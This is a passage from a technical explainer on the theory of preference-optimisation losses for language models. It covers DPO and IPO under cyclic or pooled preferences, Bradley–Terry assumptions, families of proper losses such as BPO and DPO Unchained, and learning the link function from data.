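In the cycle, no policy can bring the excess loss near zero. The best possible accuracy is 0.7, but DPO's minimiser has an accuracy of 0.5 because it leaves every ratio unchanged. The policy (0.62, 0.27, 0.11) gets two of the three pairs right, which gives it an accuracy of 0.57 but a higher log loss, 0.859. Minimising log loss over policies therefore does not always maximise accuracy. In the consistent ranking, DPO reaches the maximum accuracy of 0.7 despite its excess loss.

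High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a policy will usually choose the preferred response. Training can raise that response's probability relative to the other one's, but the policy may still choose the worse response more often because the reference policy favoured it. Both responses can also become less likely during training.

### The minimiser depends on which pairs people compare

If people compare only two of the three pairs, some policy fits both exactly. The table shows the DPO minimiser for β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

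| Pairs compared | Cycle | Consistent ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.53, 0.30, 0.17) |
| 1–2 and 2–3 | (0.62, 0.27, 0.11) | (0.62, 0.27, 0.11) |
| 2–3 and 1–3 | (0.11, 0.62, 0.27) | (0.41, 0.41, 0.18) |
| 1–2 and 1–3 | (0.27, 0.11, 0.62) | (0.54, 0.23, 0.23) |

In the cycle, any of the three responses can rank first, depending on which pair is missing. Each of the last three rows has zero excess loss on its own pairs, so validating on the same pairs would not expose the problem.

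The DPO minimiser can depend on the sampling distribution even when every pair is compared. Chen and colleagues prove that it is the same for all sampling distributions only if Bradley–Terry holds. They consider a distribution that almost always draws one of two responses, so the minimiser must fit that pair almost perfectly. A policy that minimised the loss for every distribution would therefore have to fit every pair, and Bradley–Terry would hold.

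Suppose response 1 makes up 60% of the draws in the cycle and the other two make up 20% each. Response 3, which beats response 1, then gets a probability of 0.45 with β = 1 and 0.96 with β = 0.1.

Chen and colleagues' condition for the minimum also shows how DPO ranks responses. Let μ be the distribution of the sampled responses. At the minimum, every response's predicted win rate against draws from μ equals its actual win rate:

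Σ_j μ_j σ(r_k − r_j) = Σ_j μ_j p(k ≻ j)

where r_k is the implicit reward of response k. The left-hand side rises with r_k, so a response has a higher implicit reward exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

A response can therefore beat every other response more often than not and still not rank first. Suppose response 1 beats responses 2 and 3 with probability 0.55 each, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.9. With uniform sampling, response 2 has the highest average win rate. Response 1 ranks first only if response 3 is sampled less than one-eighth of the time. IPO ranks responses by the same win rates. Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution makes IPO rank such a winner first for every set of preferences that has one, although some distribution does for any particular set.

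Sampling cannot change the ranking of responses if the preferences satisfy strong transitivity, every response has some chance of appearing, and the draws are independent. Strong transitivity means that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C at least as strongly as in either of those comparisons. The consistent ranking above satisfies this condition, so under such sampling its probabilities can change but its order cannot.

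Developers can also build comparisons that fit the Bradley–Terry model by design. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds if the winner and the loser are drawn independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋, and that the score is then log(p₊/p₋). For example, a developer might pair responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one and always label the strong model's response the winner. If the weak model is also the reference policy and β = 1, the DPO minimiser is p₊, the strong model's distribution. This avoids the inconsistency because the labels don't depend on anyone's preferences.

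### Repeated training on the model's own responses

The sampled responses often come from the model itself, and the next round of training changes them. Chen and colleagues study this with IPO. In each round, a share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference policy is a weighted geometric mean of the current policy, with weight α, and a fixed policy.

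Take a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability ½ + a. If the fixed policies are uniform, the uniform policy reproduces itself in every round. But policies that start near it oscillate for ever if

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1

where τ is IPO's penalty (Chen and colleagues use its reciprocal). In the 70% cycle, a is 0.2. With a fixed reference policy, all samples from the current policy and τ = 0.1, the left-hand side is 1.33. If response 1 is common in one round, training favours response 3, then response 2, which beats it, and then response 1 again. With τ = 0.2, a second theorem guarantees that the policy settles at the uniform one from any starting point. If the reference policy is always the previous policy (α = 1), sampling any share of responses from the current policy makes the uniform policy unstable.

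With α = 1, repeated training on the consistent 70% ranking ends with a policy that always gives response 1, although people choose response 3 over it 30% of the time. A smaller α prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still give response 1 almost every time.

Chen and colleagues simulated 3,000 rounds of training on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several attributes. For each pair of responses, they picked an attribute at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability. Of the sets of four responses they kept, 118 had cyclic preferences and 4,924 had strongly transitive ones. Raising α or λ/τ increased oscillation in the cyclic sets and concentration in the transitive sets. The simulations do not show how common oscillation is in practice, because they updated only four probabilities at a time, without a language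 model, and the random choice of attributes helped create the cycles.

### Pooling people who disagree

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. If a third of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3, a third 2, 3, 1 and a third 3, 1, 2, then 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each two-thirds of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) relates the average squared curl of pooled preferences to how often three random responses form such a cycle, with less weight on cycles in which one preference is close to 50%.

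Training data usually do not record who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that if all pairs are equally common, fitting rewards with log loss ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. The earlier condition on average win rates extends this result to cases where some pairs are more common than others.

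Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, presents a stronger link, in which DPO multiplies each response's reference probability by an amount proportional to its win rate. In general, those amounts only have the same order as the win rates. In the earlier example with a target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), response 1's win rate is 1.3 times response 2's, but DPO makes response 1 twice as likely as response 2.

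Borda counting doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, the average user gains 1.2, but users prefer the information in only 20% of comparisons. If the reference policy gives both options equal probability, DPO with β = 0.1 makes the other content about a million times as likely as the information.

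If the low-income students gained only 1 unit, the information would do harm on average, but the comparisons would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only anonymous comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose that three annotators rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3 and two rank them 2, 1, 3. Across all the annotators' pairwise comparisons, response 1 has 8 wins and response 2 has 7. If the two annotators who prefer response 2 instead rank response 1 last, it drops to 6 wins and response 2 comes first. A proper loss does not prevent this, because it gives annotators no reason to report their true preferences. It only ensures that the model minimises its expected loss by accurately predicting the preferences they report.

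### Models of the annotator

Bradley–Terry is also a claim about how people choose. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that an annotator has an ideal distribution of responses, p*, and prefers y to y′ with probability p*(y)/(p*(y) + p*(y′)). Fitting rewards with log loss then recovers log p*, up to a constant, and DPO gives

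π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p*(y)^(1/β)

With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, DPO learns the policy (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) from an earlier section, rather than the annotator's ideal distribution, p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). But she might instead be judging improvements over the reference policy, as DPO's formula assumes. The same choices would then mean that her ideal distribution is (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), and DPO would have recovered it. Comparisons cannot show which description is right, because her choices are the same under both.

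For text, the simple rule favours short sentences because long texts have low probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities as p*. Under the rule, the simulated annotator still preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to those of at least 30 about 97% of the time. Correcting for length reduced this to 5%.

Mixing annotators causes a more serious mismatch. In another simulation, one person likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, and the data do not record who tasted which pair. The model learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wants. Borda counting, which ranks options by their average win rate against the alternatives, helps to explain this. On the simulation's temperature scale from −10 to 10, the favourites are at −2.5 and 2.5, and the second person makes 60% of the comparisons. If both always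 chose the coffee closer to their favourite, the win rate would rise only from 0.70 at the cold favourite to 0.80 at the hot one, with 0.75 halfway between. Behaviour cloning from the two people's own orders would serve iced coffee 40% of the time and hot coffee the rest.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect with sentences. Half of the preferences came from a simulated annotator who liked short sentences and half from one who liked long ones, and the trained model often wrote medium-length sentences. When a single annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who made each comparison, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

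### Responses that mean the same thing

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when responses are nearly identical. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Adding "feline" to the choice between "dog" and "cat" should not affect how many people choose "dog". But the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to several options assumes that adding an option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two others. Under this assumption, if "cat" and "feline" are equally good answers, the share for "dog" must fall from a half to a third.

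This assumption can reverse the learned ranking. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another, and everyone chooses among two versions of the first idea and one of the second. The three options get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. Minimising log loss fits these shares exactly, so the less popular idea gets the highest reward.

In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated human judges who preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs learned this preference. When each question came with three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, the simulated judges still chose an answer from GPT-4 about 70% of the time, but the reward model favoured GPT-3.5.

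When answers are compared in pairs, these preferences fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, since versions of the same idea beat each other half the time and versions of different ideas always split 60 to 40. DPO then multiplies the reference policy's odds between the two ideas by 1.5^(1/β), however many versions each idea has. Xu and colleagues show that the number of versions does affect inclusive learning, which uses the policy's own probabilities as Bradley–Terry strengths. If there are 10 versions of the popular idea and n of the other, inclusive learning gives the popular idea a total probability of 15/(15 + n) when data are plentiful, which is 0.6 for n = 10 but 0.13 for n = 100. Long answers usually have more possible wordings than short ones, so the method would tend to favour ideas that take longer to express.

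### What "true policy" could mean

One answer is that there is a right response and people judge it imperfectly. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, note that this view justifies maximum likelihood. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, minimising log loss ranks responses by their average value if the errors in people's judgements are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Ge and colleagues argue that the view is wrong for questions on which people disagree because they hold different values.

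A second possibility is to maximise average benefit. This policy would include the Pell Grant information, but developers cannot identify the policy from anonymous comparisons. They would need ratings of how much each response matters to people, and ordinary least squares recovers the averages from such ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

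Voting theory offers requirements for a ranking that don't depend on how strongly people feel. Ge and colleagues use two of them. A response should rank above another if everyone prefers it, and the ranking should match the majority's view of every pair whenever some available ranking does. Log loss fails both requirements when rewards are linear in a fixed set of features. Without that restriction it meets the first, but the 55% example shows that it still fails the second. Ge and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies both. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives another, which adds a separate adjustment to each response's linear score, although it is not obvious what adjustment a response outside the data should get. No rule can have every attractive property. Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, a rule that always respects unanimity and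 ranks each pair using only people's views of that pair must let one person dictate the result.

When majority preferences form a cycle, any single ranking contradicts at least one of them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes an alternative called a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. For the 70% cycle it is the uniform distribution, which DPO also returns when sampling is equal and the reference policy is uniform. If one response beats all the others, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1, even if it wins only 55% of the time. A maximal lottery is a Nash equilibrium, and Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards such an equilibrium using a model of pairwise preferences, so it does not need a single score for each response.

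All these targets combine people's views into one policy, but a developer might prefer to keep track of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method predicts a distribution of scores for each response. They tested it on data in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to get around safety training. Ranking responses by a very low percentile of their predicted scores reduced that rate to 13.4%, but also reduced accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. The test covered the reward models, not policies trained on them.

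If the developer knows who is asking, the prompt can include that information. The model can then recommend iced coffee to one person and hot coffee to the other, and each person's preferences may fit Bradley–Terry even though the pooled preferences do not. This works less well when people care about the answers that others receive. If one person asks a chatbot how to make a bomb and another doesn't want it to explain that to anyone, personalising the answers does not resolve their disagreement.

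## Families of preference losses and what their properness guarantees

For each comparison, the DPO and IPO losses depend only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses. As Tang, Guo and colleagues pointed out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), predicting the winner from the sign of this difference is binary classification, which already had many losses. Log loss gives DPO and squared loss gives IPO. Others, such as the exponential loss behind AdaBoost, a classification algorithm from the 1990s, had no counterpart in preference optimisation yet.

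Tang and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises a loss is optimal, under the KL penalty, for the reward function that minimises the same loss. Different losses can select different reward functions, so losses in the same family need not share a target policy. Log loss recovers the Bradley–Terry reward up to a constant, while squared loss recovers average win rates. Two later constructions build families from proper losses, but only one keeps DPO's target policy.

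### Matching a ratio of preference probabilities

Let u be the implicit reward of response y minus that of response y′. DPO predicts that y wins with probability σ(u), so its predicted odds against y are R = e^(−u). The true odds against y are S = p(y′ ≻ y)/p(y ≻ y′), which is 1/2 for responses 1 and 2 in the running example. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) train the policy to make R equal to S, a method they call Bregman preference optimisation (BPO).

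The developer picks a strictly convex function φ on the positive numbers and measures the error by its Bregman divergence,

φ(S) − φ(R) − φ′(R)(S − R)

which is zero only if R = S. Nobody knows S, but training can do without it. The only term that involves both S and the policy is φ′(R)S. Averaging over the comparisons that y wins gives this term a weight of p(y ≻ y′), and multiplying by S turns that weight into p(y′ ≻ y). The result is an average of φ′(R) over the comparisons that y loses. Swapping the names of the responses turns R into 1/R, so the loss for a recorded comparison, with y as the winner, is

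φ′(R)R − φ(R) − φ′(1/R)

One choice of φ gives the DPO loss, log(1 + R). BPO keeps DPO's sigmoid and varies the strictly proper loss applied to the predicted win probability.

Kim and colleagues prove that the minimiser is DPO's target policy for every valid φ. When the divergence is zero, the odds are right for every pair, and these odds determine the policy, as they did for DPO. The theorem assumes that the model has enough capacity, that the data cover all pairs, and that the reference policy, the target policy and people's preferences never give probability zero.

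The proof also assumes the Bradley–Terry model. The previous section's consistent 70% ranking violates that model, and the two losses then have different minimisers: (0.53, 0.30, 0.17) for DPO and (0.51, 0.31, 0.18) for φ(R) = (R − 1)².

### Different weights on the same comparisons

The choice of φ affects how strongly each comparison changes the policy. Kim and colleagues recommend a family with an adjustable parameter λ, which they call scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA). Its loss pushes u upwards with strength (R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ))/4. The table compares this strength with DPO's for three predictions about a recorded winner.

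| Loss | Odds of 100 to 1 against the winner | Even odds | Odds of 100 to 1 on the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| SBA, λ = 0 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SBA, λ = 1 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 25 |

The last column matters when the data contain only one judgement of each pair. In that case DPO's log-ratios diverge, but the gradient driving them shrinks. With λ above zero, the gradient eventually grows as the gap widens, and with λ at or above zero, the loss has no lower bound. Kim and colleagues found that gradients could become very large, so in their dialogue experiments they clipped R at 0.01, which removes the gradient once the predicted odds on the winner reach 100 to 1. At their β of 0.1, the policy's own odds can still change by a factor of 10²⁰ before clipping takes effect.

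Those experiments used Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 preferred SBA's responses to the dataset's preferred responses 57.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO. SBA's responses were also more varied. Three other members of the family scored between 48.5% and 51.0%. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only SBA's lead is large enough to be interesting. The gap between SBA and DPO was wider on summaries of forum posts, at 61.0% against 47.0%.

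SimPO has a different target because it uses length-normalised probabilities and no reference policy. Applying SBA to SimPO raised the length-adjusted score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 55.9%.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results for BPO in *TokenRatio*, using six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On Mistral-7B, BPO averaged 58.3 and DPO 59.3; on Llama 3 8B, BPO averaged 65.7 and DPO 66.2. Since all these losses have the same minimiser in theory, any real difference between them must come from limited data, limited capacity, unfinished training or preferences that violate Bradley–Terry. None of the experiments measured distance from the target policy.

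### Versions for tokens and for safety

*TokenRatio* also applies ratio matching to individual tokens. It assumes that, at each position, the winner's next token beats the loser's with a Bradley–Terry probability that depends on how good each token is given the text before it. Because the preceding texts differ, the normalising terms do not cancel, and the method must estimate a correction. Under these assumptions, and with enough capacity, the minimiser of the loss is the best token-level policy.

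The assumptions don't fit well with labels for whole responses. The paper sets the probability that one response beats another to the product of the token-level probabilities. For two equally good responses of two tokens each, this gives each a 25% chance of winning, so the probabilities add up to 50% instead of 100%. The method still raised the benchmark average to 61.0 on Mistral-7B and 70.5 on Llama 3 8B.

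*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds safety by subtracting a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response. This shifts the reward difference by C when exactly one of the two responses is unsafe, and the optimality theorem still holds for the new target. With log loss, the method becomes SafeDPO, whose safety margin was previously a heuristic.

Very large penalties make training unstable, so in practice the method reverses the label when an unsafe response beats a safe one, and drops pairs in which both are unsafe. The safe response then wins every mixed pair, so the loss on those pairs has no finite minimiser and the theorem no longer applies. On two small models, the method still improved both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with SafeDPO, but it was sensitive to its settings. On the smaller model, C = 30 and λ = 0.2 worked best, and both measures fell sharply once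 λ reached 0.6.

### The three parts of "DPO Unchained"

Zhou and colleagues presented a broader construction at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. *DPO Unchained* allows the sigmoid to change as well as the loss. A method in this framework has three parts:

- A proper loss over all the responses. Its Bregman divergence replaces the KL penalty in the developer's objective, and its derivative determines the score that the policy gives each response.
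- A link F, which is a strictly increasing function that converts a difference in scores into the probability of choosing one response over another.
- A strictly proper loss for that probability.

DPO uses log loss for the first and third parts and the sigmoid for the link. The first loss has to be proper because developers often train in several rounds, and Zhou and colleagues require the policy from one round to be the best starting point for the next, whatever the new rewards are.

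The link follows from axioms about how people choose. The axioms allow people to abstain, so F(z) + F(−z) may be less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of abstaining. One axiom, which resembles the connectivity condition for DPO, requires that if people prefer one option to another, a chain of comparisons without abstentions joins the two.

Every response still has a single score, which limits the preferences the framework can describe. In the 70% ranking, F would have to equal 0.7 for all three pairs. If F is strictly increasing, the three score differences must then be equal. But the difference between responses 1 and 3 is the sum of the other two, so all three would have to be zero, which is impossible because F(0) cannot exceed one half. The same argument rules out the 70% cycle.

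### Only log loss can score each outcome separately

Theorem 5.1 of *DPO Unchained* strengthens José Bernardo's 1979 result that, with more than two outcomes, only log loss can depend only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. Bernardo assumed that the loss is smooth and has the same formula for every outcome, and the new theorem drops both assumptions.

Suppose the losses are differentiable and outcome i has loss ℓ_i(q_i). If the honest report p minimises Σ p_i ℓ_i(q_i) among reports that add up to 1, then p_i ℓ_i′(p_i) must have the same value for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, we can hold p₃ fixed while moving probability between outcomes 1 and 2. The value for outcome 3 doesn't change, so the value for outcome 1 can't change either. Therefore ℓ₁′(p₁) is a constant divided by p₁, which makes ℓ₁ a multiple of −log p₁ plus a constant. With only two outcomes,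 changing p₁ always changes p₂, so this argument doesn't apply and other losses are possible.

For example, the loss (1 − q_i)² is strictly proper for two outcomes. But for the three-action expert, who chooses with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), its minimiser is (0.67, 0.33, 0).

The published theorem is correct if the loss is proper for every target distribution, which is the condition its proof uses. As stated, though, the theorem requires properness for only one target, which is not enough to imply that the loss is log loss. For example, if the target p is known in advance, the loss (q_i − p_i)²/p_i depends only on q_i, and its expected value, Σ (q_i − p_i)², is lowest at p.

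The theorem matters for methods that replace the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward with another function of the response's own probability. Zhou and colleagues note that the first loss may be improper in two of these methods, the learned objectives of Alfano and colleagues and AlphaPO by Gupta and colleagues. An improper loss can produce a penalty that rewards a policy for leaving the reference. For example, with the squared loss above and a reference of (0.67, 0.33, 0), moving to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives a penalty of −0.024.

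Most other variants of DPO keep the KL penalty or the log-ratio and are not affected. A developer who wants a different penalty can treat each response as a separate yes-or-no event, apply a proper binary loss to each, and add the losses. The sum is proper. ORPO, which needs no reference policy, uses this design.

A method can be sound without fitting the framework. f-DPO, a variant of DPO, uses penalties called f-divergences, most of which don't come from proper losses. Yet Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, derives an explicit optimal policy for a broad class of these divergences.

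### Any increasing loss fits any link

In *DPO Unchained*, the training loss for each recorded winner is ψ(−u), where ψ is an increasing function. For DPO, ψ(z) = log(1 + e^z). Theorem 4.3, the paper's main result, states that for any strictly increasing ψ and any strictly increasing link, there is a strictly proper loss that gives rise to ψ. Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers can choose ψ freely, without tying it to a model of human choice.

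The proof constructs the loss. A loss for a yes-or-no event has two halves, ℓ₁(q) for when the event happens and ℓ₀(q) for when it doesn't, where q is the predicted probability. The functions ψ and F determine ℓ₀, and the proof then chooses ℓ₁ so that

ℓ₁′(q) = −((1 − q)/q) ℓ₀′(q)

If the true probability is p, the slope of the expected loss is ℓ₀′(q)(q − p)/q. The slope is negative for q < p and positive for q > p, so the only minimum is at q = p. The argument requires ψ to be increasing but does not require it to be convex, so it also covers non-convex losses. It does not cover IPO's squared loss, which rises again beyond its target, although IPO has its own unique minimiser.

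The loss constructed in the theorem can differ from the loss used in training. The proof allows any choice of ℓ₁, but the training loss is ψ(−u) whichever response wins, so ψ determines both halves. Take the exponential loss, with the sigmoid as the link. In the construction, the loss is e^u when y loses and −u when y wins. If y wins with probability 0.8, the expected loss is lowest at u = ln 4 = 1.386, and σ(1.386) = 0.8, the correct probability. In training, the loss is still e^u when y loses but is e^(−u) when y wins. The minimum is then at half the log odds, u = 0.693, which the sigmoid converts to 2/3 instead of 0.8.

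We can still call the exponential loss proper, but only under a different link. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = ψ′(u)/ψ′(−u)

so each loss used in this way implies its own link. For the exponential loss it is σ(2u), and σ(2 × 0.693) = 0.8. The table applies four losses to the running example, with preference probabilities of 2/3, 6/7 and 3/4, a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

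| Loss for the recorded winner | Implied link | u for a preference of 0.8 | Policy in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−u)) | σ(u) | 1.386 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| Exponential, e^(−u) | σ(2u) | 0.693 | (0.47, 0.33, 0.19) |
| Half-exponential, e^(−u/2) | σ(u) | 1.386 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| Exponential plus linear, e^(−u) − u | σ(u) | 1.386 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |

The last two losses belong to the BPO family. The half-exponential loss is SBA with λ = −0.5, and Kim and colleagues used it for the forum summaries. The loss in the final row is four times SBA with λ = 0 and combines the two halves from Zhou and colleagues' construction.

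In this example, the exponential loss has the same target as DPO with twice the β, so setting its β to 0.5 would give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). This may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found that different losses performed similarly once they had tuned β for each.

### The toy experiment with non-convex losses

Zhou and colleagues tried a non-convex loss that equals e^(−u) when u is at least ln(2/a), and a − (a²/4)e^u when u is lower. The second piece keeps the loss below a, however wrong the prediction is. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for 200 steps, each using eight comparisons from UltraFeedback. An automatic judge compared its responses on AlpacaEval 2 with those of a model trained with the exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the model trained with the non-convex loss won 44.6% of the time with a = 10, 54.5% with a = 6 and 53.0% with a = 3.

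The researchers present this as an illustration and draw no firm conclusions. The loss with a = 10 produced the largest gap even though it differs from the exponential loss only when u is below −1.6, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs. The experiment did not include DPO.

The non-convex loss also fails to recover the true policy when preferences are strong enough. The implied odds ψ′(u)/ψ′(−u) stay at a²/4 for all u above ln(a/2). If the true odds are higher, the expected loss keeps falling as u grows, so no finite u minimises it. This happens for preferences above 69% with a = 3, above 90% with a = 6 and above 96% with a = 10. In the running example with a = 3, minimising the loss drives the policy towards (0.59, 0.41, 0), even though people choose response 3 over response 2 a quarter of the time. Theorem 4.3 still holds for this ψ, but it uses a different second half of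 the loss.

### Margins as abstentions

SimPO requires the winner to lead by a margin γ, so its loss is −log σ(u − γ), where u is now the difference between SimPO's own scores. Zhou and colleagues show that such margins fit their framework. Adding a constant to one half of a proper loss leaves it proper, because the report doesn't affect how often that half applies. The constant also shifts the link to σ(u − γ). With γ = 1 and equally good responses, this link gives each response a 27% chance of being chosen and abstention a 46% chance.

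Most preference datasets record a choice for every pair, in which case the margin distorts the policy, as an earlier section showed. Training with the margin can fail even if people abstain exactly as the link predicts. If the true score difference is 1 and γ = 1, people choose the first response 50% of the time, the second 12%, and neither 38%. If the developer trains only on the recorded choices, the loss is lowest at a difference of 2.2. To recover the true difference, the developer would have to keep the abstentions and apply a strictly proper binary loss to whether the first response was chosen.

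When the labels are left unchanged, the safety term in *BSO* changes sign if the two responses swap places, so the two win probabilities still add up to 1. SimPO subtracts its margin from the winner's score in either order, so its two probabilities add up to less than 1.

### Learning the link from the data

We cannot learn from strict properness whether people choose according to σ(u), σ(2u) or some other link. Kallus therefore treats the link as unknown. For each candidate policy, one of his methods finds the increasing link that makes the recorded choices most probable, and then it selects the policy with the best fit.

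This can work because score differences have to add up, and a wrong link would stretch some more than others, so they would no longer do so. Kallus proves that if the data contain enough different combinations of score differences, they determine all the differences up to a common scale. His recovery guarantee also assumes that the model can represent the target and that the comparisons cover the responses the reference policy gives.

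The running example has too few responses for this. With a uniform reference policy, the policy (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has score differences of 0.22, 1.39 and 1.61. A strictly increasing link can map these to the preference probabilities 2/3, 3/4 and 6/7, so this policy fits the preferences as well as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) does.

More responses would determine the shape of the link but not the common scale of the scores, however many comparisons are collected. Halving every score and replacing σ(u) with σ(2u) leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, and the logistic and exponential losses differ in exactly this way. In Kallus's method, the developer fixes the scale by choosing how far the policy may move from the reference. In the running example, the logistic policy has a KL divergence of 0.20 from the reference and the exponential policy 0.06. If the developer sets the divergence to 0.20 and rescales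 the scores to match, both losses give the policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).
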